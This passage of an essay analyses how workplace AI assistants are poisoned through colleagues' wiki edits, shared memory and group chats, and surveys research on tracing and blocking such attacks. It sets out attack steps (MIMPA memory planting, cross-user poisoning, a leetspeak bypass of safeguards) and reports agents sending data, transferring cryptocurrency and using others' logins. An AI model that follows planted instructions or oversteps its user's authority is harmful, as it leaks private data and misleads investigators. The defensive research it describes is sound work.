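Before all this, the system tries the shortcut of masking the bad answer where it appears in a passage. The replay masks words in a stored prompt, so it doesn't repeat the search. If investigators edited the page and asked the question again, the search might return different passages, and they couldn't tell whether the edit or the new passages had changed the answer.

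Cui and Liu measured the overlap between the words their system marked and the words the attacker planted, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their system's average score across four small open-weight models ranged from 0.77 to 0.98, depending on the attack and the collection. A version of RAGOrigin that they adapted to mark words scored between 0.38 and 0.82.

An investigator who has an exact phrase can search the page history for the edit that introduced it, which would trace the phrase on Ravi's or Mara's page to one account. However, Cui and Liu counted only attacks in which the answer matched text in a retrieved passage. Mara's sentence asks for an action and needn't contain any of the words in the resulting message, so the shortcut wouldn't help, though the slower search might still work.

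### From the answer to the action

Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, start from an action, which is closer to Tom's case. An agent may make dozens of tool calls for one request, some for the user and some for the attacker. When an auditor reports a suspicious call, AgentTracer works backwards:

1. It finds the call in the log and cuts out the section between that call and the user's most recent request before it.
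2. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to link each call to the material that prompted it.
3. It builds a list of what the request allows, including steps the user didn't mention. Sending a report, for example, requires finding and reading it first.
4. It marks each call whose action, target or conditions fall outside this list.
5. It follows the marked calls back to the earliest one. If that call was based on outside content, AgentTracer reports the content as the source of the attack.

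In Tom's case, the auditor would flag the message sent to the project mailbox. Tom asked about invoices and rules, so sending the rates was outside his request, and the auditor should be able to trace it to the wiki page.

Yao and colleagues hid 600 successful attacks among five months of ordinary logs, with 1,800 harmless requests and 9,000 harmless tool calls. In 94% of cases, AgentTracer identified the exact log line where the planted text entered. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it again scored 94%, compared with 76% for AgentArmor, the best of seven alternatives, and 70% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which read the same logs directly.

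Two of the alternatives, NeuroTaint and ARGUS, are similar to leave-one-out, since they remove or replace material and check whether the action still happens. NeuroTaint reached 40% and ARGUS reached 70%. Yao and colleagues explain that such methods also report legitimate material that influenced the action, as happened with Ravi's page.

If a company could trace Mara's message with 94% reliability, the accountability argument would be noticeably stronger. In the earlier illustration, raising the tracing premise from 0.5 to 0.94 lifts the chance of punishment from 12.5% to

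P = 0.94 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 23.5%,

and the loss would have to be a little over four times the gain to make the attack a bad bargain, instead of eight.

I expect a lower figure in practice, for three reasons. Each test attack had a single entry point, so the 94% doesn't cover attacks in which two pages work together. AgentTracer also needs records of the agent's reasoning. When Yao and colleagues linked calls by their order in time instead, accuracy fell from 91% to 74%. Finally, someone must report the suspicious message before tracing can begin.

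The list of allowed actions creates the most awkward problem in detecting attacks by colleagues. If a user tells an agent to configure a system according to a manual, AgentTracer lets the manual supply the steps. If Tom says "approve these invoices according to the checklist", Mara's checklist may supply steps in the same way, and the step that sends out the rates could look authorised. The check might still flag the recipient or the use of a private file, but the instruction itself would no longer stand out. This problem is more likely with colleagues than with strangers because people often ask assistants to follow a colleague's procedure and much less often a stranger's.

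### What the company must store

Every method that replays an event needs a record of it. Cui and Liu's system stores the search results, the passages that went into the prompt, the whole prompt with the position of each passage, and the answer. AgentTracer requires the user's request, the reasoning records, and the tool calls with their results. Mara's case also requires a record of who wrote each version and which version of the model was used.

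| Stored when the assistant runs | What investigators can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Search results in order, including those left out of the prompt | Find planted spares that would move up after a deletion |
| Exact text of each passage | Test the wording the assistant read |
| Position of each passage in the prompt | Repeat the same input, since a different order may produce a different output |
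| Version of each page and the account that wrote it | Get from a guilty sentence to a person |
| Tool calls, their results and reasoning records | Follow an action back through the earlier steps |
| Version and settings of the model | Rule out that an upgrade explains a different result |

A list of file names, which is roughly what several products' audit logs offer, isn't enough if Mara later deletes her sentence. No method can score a deleted text, and replaying Tom's question would produce no theft, whichever passage the investigator removes. Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on a collection that changed after the attack, and its error rates stayed at 3% or below, but they changed the collection by adding ten relevant texts per question and left the planted ones in place.

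The file-swapping attacks by Yang and colleagues are the extreme case because they restore the original files afterwards. Within minutes of the theft, an investigator may find every file as its author left it, which would suggest that the agent acted without outside influence.

A stored copy of the prompt would preserve the planted text but could point to the wrong person. The text appeared in place of someone else's file, so the log may list it under that file's name and lead the investigator to the colleague who owns the original. To avoid this, the company also needs the file server's record of which account wrote to that location and when, to the minute.

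Storing all this creates a security risk, because the prompts contain whatever private material each user's assistant has read. An archive of them would be a more valuable target than Tom's list. A company could reduce the risk by storing a version number and a digital fingerprint of each passage instead of the text. That works only if the wiki keeps every old version and an editor like Mara can't delete them.

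## How shared memory and group chats lose the author

Investigators can trace a planted sentence to Mara because the wiki stores each version of a page with the account that wrote it. Many assistants also keep their own notes. They save summaries of conversations and reuse them weeks later, sometimes for a person who took no part in the conversation. Shared memory means notes or past conversations that an assistant stores and reuses for more than one person.

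Suppose the finance team's assistant has a shared memory. Mara is discussing invoices in the team's channel and mentions that contractor rates go to the project mailbox before approval. At the end of the week, the assistant condenses the channel into a few notes, one of which lists this as a step in the team's procedure. When Tom next asks for help with invoices, the assistant retrieves the note and follows it. Mara's message may still be in the channel, but the note doesn't link to it. An investigator who removes passages from the assistant's context one at a time would correctly identify the note as the cause, but the only author on record would be the assistant.

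### From several people's remarks to one note

Companies have a good reason to pool what their assistants learn, because one employee's assistant may already have worked out a procedure that another's needs. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system for organisations in which each employee has a personal copy of the same agent. ShareMem pools procedures across the copies and keeps each person's preferences separate. On a test of web navigation, agents with pooled procedures got 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points more steps right than agents limited to their own user's history.

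To make a procedure reusable, ShareMem prompts a language model to remove details specific to its source and merge it with similar procedures. This is reasonable for a procedure such as how to test code, but the merged version may contain steps from several employees, and no one can tell who contributed each step unless the system records it separately.

Researchers have paid less attention to records of a text's origin than to memory itself. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) classifies 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, and finds more work on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or repairing it. One of the six properties it examines for each stored item is provenance, the record of the item's author, source and any later changes.

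In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how summarising affects the record of a claim's origin. They built 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states something directly, for example that they live in Seattle. In the other, the same claim comes from a source without the authority to settle the matter, such as a third party's report that the user never confirms. Seven language models then wrote memories from these conversations under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from widely used memory software.

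In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model turned at least some unconfirmed claims into notes that looked like established facts. In the other one, it saved no unconfirmed claims. On average, the models left out 74.0% of these claims, saved 8.2% with the limits of the source intact, and saved 17.8% without them. So about two thirds of the unconfirmed claims that reached memory (17.8 out of 26.0) lost the information that should have limited their use.

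Better instructions help a good deal. When the researchers required the model to save the claim, 55.8% of the unconfirmed claims came to look like facts. When they also told it to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim, the figure fell to 9.9%.

These results give a rough idea of how much shared memory could weaken the accountability argument. AgentTracer found the entry point of an attack in 94% of cases, which in the earlier illustration gave a 23.5% chance of punishment. Suppose it leads investigators to a note instead of a page, and that only 8.2 out of 26.0 notes, or 32%, still indicate their source. Then

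P = 0.94 × 0.32 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5%,

and the attacker's loss would have to be more than 13 times the gain, instead of a little over four. The 32% is a stand-in, because Zhan and colleagues distinguished kinds of source (a user, the assistant, a tool) and not individual colleagues. A company that links each note to the original messages would avoid the loss.

### One agent's claim as the team's experience

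A claim can also gain influence by being in memory. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) tests this with an attack called MIMPA. Three AI agents each answer a multiple-choice question, read the other two answers and then answer again, and the majority decides. One of the agents is malicious. It has the rights of an ordinary participant, so it can speak in the discussion but cannot write to the memory or alter what the others say. The agents stand in for colleagues, and no people took part.

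The attack works as follows:

1. The malicious agent knows a question the team will face later and the wrong answer it wants the team to give.
2. Among the ten questions that come before it, the agent picks three that resemble the later one.
3. It answers these three correctly, but adds a false correction that applies only to the later question.
4. If the team gets the earlier question right, the system saves the whole discussion as an example of success.
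5. When the later question arrives, the system retrieves the most similar successes and gives them to all three agents.
6. The malicious agent points out that the saved correction fits the question.

For comparison, Ahn and Chang had the malicious agent state the same correction directly, with nothing planted in memory. They used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (academic reasoning), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams). The table shows how often the team switched to the attacker's answer on questions it got right without an attack.

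| Condition | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker states the correction, nothing in memory | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| Correction in memory, attacker absent | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Correction in memory, attacker present | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Same, minus attacks that an auditor flagged | 15.7% | 45.8% | 67.2% |

When an honest agent replaces the attacker, the saved correction still changes about half of the medical answers. Someone who reviewed only that discussion would find three honest participants. In the workplace version, Mara could be on holiday or have left the company when her claim causes harm.

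One of the questions asks who said "Let them eat cake". When the malicious agent argued for Marie Antoinette in the discussion, an honest agent objected that Rousseau had attributed the words to an unnamed princess. When the same claim came from memory, an honest agent also noted that the attribution was unreliable, but chose Marie Antoinette because the saved correction matched the question.

The figures in the table are for GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. Google's Gemma 4 31B was better at rejecting the direct claim, which changed at most 7.6% of its answers, but the version in memory changed 88% to 93%. The ability to question a colleague's argument evidently doesn't carry over to the team's past work.

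The attack succeeded less often with G-Memory, a system that organises past discussions more selectively. The success rate fell to 22.2%, 34.2% and 39.5% on the three benchmarks, partly because G-Memory retrieved a planted record in only 51% to 58% of the cases where one was in memory, compared with at least 87% for the simple memory.

The simple memory saves discussions word for word, so an investigator could still find the reply in which the correction first appeared. The other agents discount the claim's origin because the system presents each record as a verified team success. The team did answer the earlier question correctly, but nobody had checked the extra sentence in one agent's reply.

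The auditor was a separate model, GPT-5.4 mini, which read the three planting discussions and the final one afterward and gave each a suspicion score. On MMLU-Pro it flagged at least one of the four in 64% of cases, since agents can work out those answers and the false claim conflicts with their reasoning. On the medical questions that rate was 22%, and it flagged a planting discussion in only 3% of cases. A false exception about a drug looks much like a true one to a reader without medical training, and a false exception about one supplier's invoices would be just as hard to spot for anyone outside finance.

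The last row of the table somewhat overstates the auditor's success. It counts a flagged attack as a failed attack, but the audit happens after the team has already given the wrong answer. Ahn and Chang also don't report a false alarm rate for harmless discussions, which a company would need before using such flags against its staff.

The set-up favours the attacker in other ways. The attacker knew the exact sequence of questions and which one to target, whereas Mara knows only roughly what Tom asks each month. The simple memory also checked each answer against an answer key before saving the discussion, and few offices have a similar check. Without one, a planted claim might get into memory more easily but have less influence once there.

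### Instructions that stay in a group chat

A group chat can cause similar trouble without any summary. An assistant shared in a channel has to accept requests from everyone there, and one person's request stays in the conversation while the assistant works for someone else. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this attack cross-user poisoning. In its example, one member asks the assistant to include a certain link in all reminders. When another member later asks about their own reminder, they receive the link with it. The attacker needs only an ordinary group message, with no hidden text or document.

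The researchers attacked two existing assistants, Continua and ElizaOS, on their own Discord server, using several accounts they controlled. Continua had safeguards against carrying instructions from one user to another, but the researchers got around them by making the assistant write in leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Their link then appeared in another user's reminder. ElizaOS transferred cryptocurrency to another user's account.

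For a more systematic test, they adapted 111 tasks from existing benchmarks so that several simulated users worked on them together. They then inserted attacker messages and ran the tests with and without a filter that screens incoming messages for prompt injection.

| Model | Attack success | Attack success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% |
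| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 18.8% | 6.8% |

The same models were much better at ignoring instructions planted in material they retrieved. On the Slack tasks, Sonnet 4 followed 1% of the planted instructions and 98% of the instructions that arrived as group messages. GPT-4.1 followed 2% and 82%, respectively. Group messages carry the "user" label, so the models treated them as requests to follow. A stricter filter wouldn't fix the problem, because it would also block the ordinary requests that make a group assistant useful.

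These tests used models from 2025, which are well behind today's. Newer models are much better at resisting attacks hidden in web pages and documents, but telling one group member from another is a different kind of problem, so that improvement isn't evidence that they can do it.

The attack also lasts across tasks. When five tasks followed a single attack, most successful attacks affected at least four of them. Patlan and colleagues suggest that models treat the conversation as a shared history of user and assistant messages, largely without distinguishing which user wrote each message.

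The author is easier to find in a group chat than in a memory of summaries, because the chat log has a name beside each message. But Dana, the member with the odd reminder, still has to suspect that the cause is in the channel. In the simulation she wouldn't see the attacker's message, since each user sees only messages about their own task. In an ordinary Slack channel she could scroll back, but she would be looking for a harmless-looking request that someone made days earlier about something else.

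The proposed defence uses a small model to assign each person to a task group, and the assistant then sees only that group's part of the conversation. This reduced attack success to zero in all three test environments. It also made the assistant somewhat less useful, because the model sometimes put people in the wrong group and they lost access to information they needed. The share of completed Slack tasks fell from 81.3% to 66.7%. In the other two environments, the share rose by about three points in one and fell by about three in the other.

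The defence works best against people who have no reason to be in the conversation. Patlan and colleagues point out that it does nothing against an attacker in the same group as the victim. This is a serious gap when the attacker is an authenticated colleague. Mara and Tom both deal with contractor invoices, so any sensible grouping would put them together.

Verified accounts help against a related attack, in which someone creates many identities to try to join every group. The researchers recommend user authentication and limits on message rates to stop this. A company that gives each employee one account already has part of this defense.

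### The same errors without an attacker

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that built APEX-Harm, runs its tests without a malicious user. It uses MURMUR's Slack tasks and an agent called EHRAgent, which writes code to query hospital databases and reuses its earlier solutions. In each test, one user sets a convention that is reasonable for their own work, and another user later asks for something related.

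In one Slack case, a user and the assistant agree that the #general channel is for official announcements only. Later, someone else asks the assistant to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which is #general. The assistant posts it in #random instead, where about half as many people will see it. In a hospital case, one user wants "last year" to mean the past 12 months, and the agent applies this to a later user who means the calendar year.

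Such conventions changed the later user's result in 57% of the Slack runs, and in 60% and 71% of runs on two hospital databases. The researchers designed each convention to cause an error elsewhere and chose related later tasks that the agent completed correctly without it, so these figures don't estimate how often this happens in an office. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The experiment does show that ordinary, honest remarks can change a later user's result.

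The errors are also hard to notice. On one of the hospital databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and only 2% were missing answers. A user will look into a missing answer but probably won't question a plausible number.

Mara's note can come about in the same way. Suppose the rates on her own project really do go to the project mailbox, because the client pays the contractors and has a right to see them. She mentions this in the channel, the assistant drops the words "on this project", and Tom's assistant later sends everyone's rates to the mailbox. The channel message, the memory note and the email in the mail log would be the same as if she had planned a theft. Perfect tracing would lead to Mara in both cases but couldn't reveal her intent.

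If such accidents outnumbered attacks by 20 to one, a company that traced every case correctly would find an innocent colleague 20 times out of 21. The ratio is invented, but attackers have an incentive to keep it high by choosing claims that are true in some situations. Narrow claims may also be more effective. In Ahn and Chang's tests, stating the limited case in which the false correction applied raised its success rate from 63% to 79% on the medical questions.

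Yang and colleagues tried cleaning each interaction before the system saved it. A language model removed personal conventions and kept the reusable part, or saved nothing if it couldn't separate them. This cut the contamination rate on Slack from 57% to 6%. On the hospital databases, the rate fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the model cleaned the description of each solution but left the convention in the accompanying code.

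Cleaning could also make a real attack harder to investigate. If the system discards Mara's odd convention without keeping a copy, it prevents the harm but loses the evidence that she tried. To prevent the harm and keep the evidence, a company needs to store the original interaction in a log that the assistant doesn't read.

### Naming the owner of a stored password

One way to distinguish people in a shared memory is to write a name in each note. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested this for login details, again with no attacker. The agents worked in AppWorld, a simulated environment whose 99 fictional users have accounts with shops, mail and payment services. A shared memory held 763 of these users' logins.

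For 85% of the apps that a task required, the retrieved notes included someone else's login, but the agents rarely used them. DeepSeek's model did so in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in three of 60 with another.

In a harder case, the researchers replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's valid login and presented it as the user's record, without naming the owner. Each of the seven models used that login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. In 4 to 15 of those runs, depending on the model, the agent changed something in the other person's account.

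Naming the owner inside the note almost eliminated this misuse. Across 305 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the notes named the owners, it fell from 92 runs to one. Weaker versions were less reliable. Putting the owner's name in a tag at the end of the line cut misuse by Grok 4.7 from 28 runs to none, but misuse by Claude Sonnet 5 fell only from 31 to 28. A general instruction to use only the requester's own logins reduced Sonnet's misuse from 31 runs to 25. With the effective notes, however, each model completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory held only the user's own logins.

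This kind of misuse would lead investigators first to an innocent person. If Denise's assistant logs in to a shop with Norman's password, the shop's records show Norman's account. The task may also look like a success. In one run, the agent used another person's saved card to buy the earbuds the user asked for, and the purchase passed all nine of the benchmark's checks.

However, a name in a note is only text and can be wrong. When the notes named the requester as the owner of someone else's login, DeepSeek's model and Sonnet used that login in 13 and 19 of 35 runs. With the name at the start of each line, they used it in 32 and 30 runs, about as often as with no name. From this, So and colleagues conclude that the owner's name has to come from an authenticated session. Logging in helps here because the system can identify the session's user when it writes the note. The name is much less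 reliable if the assistant infers it from the conversation, because Mara can influence what it infers.

### Keeping the origin attached to the note

Zhan and colleagues compared preserving a claim's origin in the wording of a note with storing it as a separate label. They gave seven models a note and a task that depended on it, and counted how often the models took an action that the claim's original source didn't permit.

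| What the model received | Forbidden action taken | Permitted action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Note without its origin | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Note that describes its origin | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Note without its origin, plus a label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Note that describes its origin, plus a label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Without the origin, the models acted on forbidden and permitted claims equally often, so they could not tell the two apart. A description in words helped only a little.

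In a test covering every step from conversation to action, a model picked out the message behind each memory, and ordinary software then assigned the label according to who had sent that message. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while successful permitted tasks went from 139 to 140.

The labels are too coarse for a shared workspace. The software treats anything a user states as authorised, a tool's output as unendorsed, and the assistant's own statements as something in between. In a group channel both Mara and Tom are users, so the software would treat her remark about the mailbox as authorised. A useful label would have to name the account and indicate whether that person may decide what happens to Tom's files.

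Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, go further and enforce the origin with software outside the model. By laundering they mean that a summary drops a claim's untrusted source but keeps the part that prompts an action. For example, an instruction from a web page may come back as the user's own workflow. Their firewall stores each memory with fields that the language model cannot edit, including the source, a trust level and a history of changes. It then applies one rule:

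authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it.

If Tom's message and a web page both support a claim, the claim gets only the web page's authority. Before the agent uses a tool, the firewall compares that authority with the risk of the action. An untrusted source is enough for reading a file, but sending mail, buying something or changing a password requires the user's recorded confirmation of that specific action.

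Without a defence, attacks succeeded in up to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the test. With the firewall and accurate records, no forbidden high-risk action got through, and the confirmed ones still ran. The zero follows almost directly from the rule, because none of the attacks had a genuine confirmation and the firewall blocks whatever lacks one. The tests with damaged records are more informative:

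- With 20% of the origin records missing, still no attack succeeded, but only 81% of legitimate actions went through.
- With 10% of the confirmations forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.
- With 10% of the risky actions wrongly marked as less risky, 11.2% of attacks succeeded.

The system also has to record the origin of information before the summariser discards it. In one test, attacks succeeded 87% of the time both without a defence and with a filter that looked for signs of origin in the finished summary. In another test, an attack succeeded only 8% of the time, although 99% of the notes had lost their source. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't mean that investigators will be able to identify the authors from the memory.

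Xu and colleagues list Slack messages among the untrusted material an agent may read, so the firewall would not let Mara's remark alone trigger sending the rates. It would ask Tom to confirm, and if he approved carelessly, the record would make him look more responsible than before. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that persuade a real user to confirm. They also did not fully test memory shared between customers or agents passing authority to one another.

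Even when a post correctly names its author, an agent may not save that name to memory. *Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies social platforms where people's agents read one another's posts. In the attack it describes, a post names its publisher and quotes a conversation between the publishing agent and its user. In the quotation, "user" means the attacker. When the victim's agent saves the stated preference, it drops the context and records the preference as its own user's. Across five memory systems and six models, the attack steered the victim's agent to the attacker's tool in 92% of cases on average. A version that also aimed to collect private information succeeded in 70% of cases.

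Colleagues often paste conversations with their assistants into channels, so the same mix-up could happen at work by accident. A memory system could reduce the risk by replacing the word "user" in quoted conversations with the name of the account before summarising them.

For an investigator, the most useful memory is one that keeps the steps between a remark and its later use:

| Stored with each note | What it lets an investigator do |
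|---|---|
| Account and message number for every remark behind the note | Get from the note to Mara's message |
| The remarks as people wrote them | Check whether Mara or the summariser left out "on this project" |
| Earlier versions of the note | Find a merge that combined her remark with someone else's |
| Each occasion on which the assistant used the note, and for whom | Find other people besides Tom whom it affected |

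Chat messages have to be kept as long as the notes that link to them. If a company deletes messages after 90 days but keeps the assistant's memory indefinitely, the note about the project mailbox will still be in use after the message from Mara that it links to has been deleted.

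## Whether an assistant should trust text because a colleague wrote it

Investigators look up who wrote a passage after something has gone wrong. Software could do so beforehand and use the author's name to decide which actions the passage may trigger. If Mara's name were attached to her sentence, the software around Tom's assistant could refuse to send any email that the sentence prompted.

An AI assistant in a shared workspace needs a rule about whose text to trust. Trusting whatever colleagues write is a poor rule because it confuses who wrote the text with whether it is accurate and whether its author may give orders to the reader's assistant.

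### Author, accuracy and authority

Suppose Mara writes on the wiki that contractors must submit invoices by the 25th, and that approvers send the contractor rates to the project mailbox. The deadline is correct, and Tom's assistant should pass it on. But even if the second sentence accurately describes what one project does, Mara has no right to make Tom's assistant send anything. Tom's manager may well have the right to tell him which supplier to pay, but can still get the supplier's account number wrong.

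A login helps only with the question of authorship, and not even with that if an intruder is using the account.

*IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, distinguishes content supplied for a task from authority delegated to govern that task. If a company configures an assistant to obey a permission checker, the checker's decisions have the company's authority. A document doesn't gain that authority because someone has written in it that its decision is binding.

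*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) contains instructions for an assistant at a fictional company, TechCorp. When sources conflict, the assistant should believe internal records over anything a vendor or client wrote. It must not follow instructions in any document, because the user's request defines what it may do. The assistant should therefore trust a colleague's page over a vendor's on questions of fact, but still not follow instructions in it.

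This is a sensible division, but the model has to apply it by itself, and Ye and colleagues showed that models easily mistake one kind of text for another. The reason given for believing internal records is that TechCorp maintains them, so outside incentives don't affect them. That reason is weak here because Mara has an incentive inside the company, since her contract is up for renewal.

### The case for trusting internal text, and the case against

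Colleagues write most of the procedures that make a workplace assistant useful. An assistant that treats the company's expenses policy like a stranger's web page can do little with it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents may legitimately need to follow even external documentation, and that strict restrictions can stop them from finishing their tasks.

Distrust also produces false alarms. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many security prompts start approving them without careful thought. If Tom has to approve 50 harmless steps that come from colleagues' pages, he is less likely to notice the one that sends out the rates.

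The case against is that trusting everyone makes the company as safe as its worst account. Let q be the chance that a given account is hostile or hijacked during a year, and n the number of accounts. If the accounts are independent, the chance that at least one is hostile or hijacked is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each of 1,000 employee accounts independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being controlled by an attacker, the chance that at least one is controlled is 63%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but for any plausible figure the chance grows quickly with the number of accounts. One such account can be enough, because an intruder who steals an intern's password could plant a sentence that a colleague's assistant reads, and so reach the colleague's files without stealing the colleague's password.

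An assistant that trusts whatever a colleague shares will also trust text the colleague didn't write. The recruiter who uploads a CV with hidden instructions has a trusted account, and so does the employee in Måløy's scenario whose report contains instructions that Copilot copied from a compromised file.

### How products treat colleagues' text

GitHub makes the distinction between inside and outside most explicit. Its Agentic Workflows run AI agents on code repositories, and a filter removes less trusted content before the model sees it. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes the levels:

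- "Merged" covers changes that are already in the project's main version, whoever wrote them.
- "Approved" covers text by owners, members and collaborators.
- "Unapproved" covers text by outside contributors.
- "None" covers text by people with no history in the project.

In public repositories, the agent sees only approved and merged content by default. In private and internal repositories, GitHub applies no filter unless someone configures one. Setting the minimum to "approved" would change nothing in a private repository, because everything there already counts as approved. To keep Mara's text from the agent, an administrator would have to require merged content, block her by name or put a refusal label on the item. GitHub also offers a list of outsiders whose content should count as "approved", and suggests using it for contractors.

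GitHub acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, comments from that account keep the "approved" level. To contain the damage, it relies on other protections, such as a network firewall and limits on what the agent may output.

Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack channels, by default takes requests from anyone in a channel where it is active, according to Anthropic. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can restrict this by role. If a restricted member replies in someone else's thread, Claude receives the reply with a mark that its author can't use Claude. Claude may read the reply as context but doesn't act on it, so a colleague can write in the thread without having the authority to direct Claude.

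Outsiders face stricter defaults. Claude Tag is off in any channel that includes a guest unless an administrator turns it on, and the administrator can then limit it to that channel's own notes and connections. Guests can't approve a tool request under any setting that lets Claude answer them with this limit.

In a channel shared by colleagues, however, the security company Tenable found that an administrator sets what Claude may access, and members direct Claude within those limits with no check on what each member is individually allowed to do. If Tom's team connected its finance files to a channel that Mara belongs to, she could ask Claude for the rates.

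Other guidance does not trust text more because a colleague wrote it. The documentation for OpenClaw, the assistant program attacked in *Agents of Chaos*, warns that documents and attachments can carry hostile instructions even if only the owner can message the assistant. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) proposes hiding everything users wrote from the agent, even on trusted websites, except what cannot contain an instruction, such as prices, dates and reference numbers. That protects against unauthorised commands but not false facts, since a colleague who can edit a reference number can still send an agent to the wrong invoice.

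### Labels that travel with the text

Information-flow control uses labels on data, rather than a general attitude towards colleagues, to decide whether a tool may run. Software outside the model labels each piece of data, works out the label of anything the model derives from it, and checks the labels before running a tool. *SPA* (2026) traces the part about trust to a 1977 rule by Biba, under which less trustworthy data should not influence actions that require more trustworthy inputs.

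Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the version behind FIDES, Microsoft's research system. In the simplest form there are two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and a mixture takes the worse one:

T + T = T, and T + U = U.

If Tom's question is trusted and a web page is untrusted, everything the model writes after reading both is untrusted. A tool call that changes something goes ahead only if the context that produced it is trusted.

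A label can also be a set of people. For trust, it lists everyone who could have written the text, and combining two texts joins their sets. For secrecy, it lists everyone who may read the text, and combining two texts keeps only the people on both lists. Software can then allow a message only if

recipients ⊆ people who may read the content.

Suppose an assistant is about to send the contractor rates to the project mailbox. One check is whether everyone who can read the mailbox may also read the rates. Only Tom and Ravi may read the rates, but Mara can read the mailbox too, so the message fails. The check does not require knowing who wrote the sentence that prompted the message.

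### FIDES, CaMeL and the tasks they lose

With simple labelling, one untrusted page makes the assistant's whole context untrusted. FIDES avoids some of this by storing untrusted results under placeholder names, so the planning model can pass an email on without reading it. If the task requires understanding the email, a second model with no tools reads it and stores its summary under another placeholder. The planning model can also receive a yes-or-no answer to a question such as whether the email requests a meeting. A single yes or no is unlikely to carry a planted instruction.

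Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated offices, banks, travel agencies and Slack workspaces. Against an ordinary agent without label checks, 152 planted instructions succeeded, but none succeeded with the checks. The table shows the share of tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
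|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the tasks lost to the checks, except in travel, where many tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context anyway. A stronger model also helps. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%. But many of the lost banking tasks fail by design, because they ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment, and reading the file makes the context untrusted. Following a colleague's written procedure is the same kind of task.

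The result of zero successful attacks also depends on correct labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks uses. A company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. Costa and colleagues give a search of a corporate database as an example of a trusted source, in contrast to the public web. A company that applied this to its wiki would mark Mara's sentence as trusted, and the check on trusted context would let it through.

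CaMeL, also from 2025, restricts the planning model further. Debenedetti and colleagues designed it, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program for the whole task.
2. A second model, with no tools, processes the documents when the program needs it.
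3. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks security policies before each tool call.

For Tom's question, the program would search the wiki, summarise the rules, look up the open invoices and show him the result. Mara's sentence reaches only the model without tools, so it can't add a step that sends mail, but it can still corrupt the summary Tom reads.

The program may contain branches for outcomes the planning model predicted, but text the program reads later can't add new ones. So CaMeL can't carry out a procedure whose steps appear only on the page it opens. *SoK* (2026) adds that CaMeL assumes a trustworthy request and correct policies, and that several steps may together cause a leak even if the policies permit each one.

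### The 2026 successors

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES. Prudentia gives the planning model the labels and policies so the model can plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a document, which then counts as trusted if the user agrees. For an email that lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of approving ten actions. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of the AgentDojo tasks with about 19 human interventions in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% with about 37. With o3-mini and no human help, Prudentia completed 59.1% and FIDES 50.1%.

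These figures assume that people approve and refuse correctly. The threat model also excludes instructions inside trusted sources, so it doesn't cover Mara if the company classes her as trusted.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) let the agent alternate between reading data and calling tools. Their system, ELBA, lowers the agent's privileges to those of the source it has just read, as David C recommended. ELBA completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies on.

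All the models Zhou and colleagues tested resisted the benchmark's ordinary attacks even without policies, so the researchers tested the worst case by forcing the part of the agent that read planted text to obey it. Without policies, up to 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

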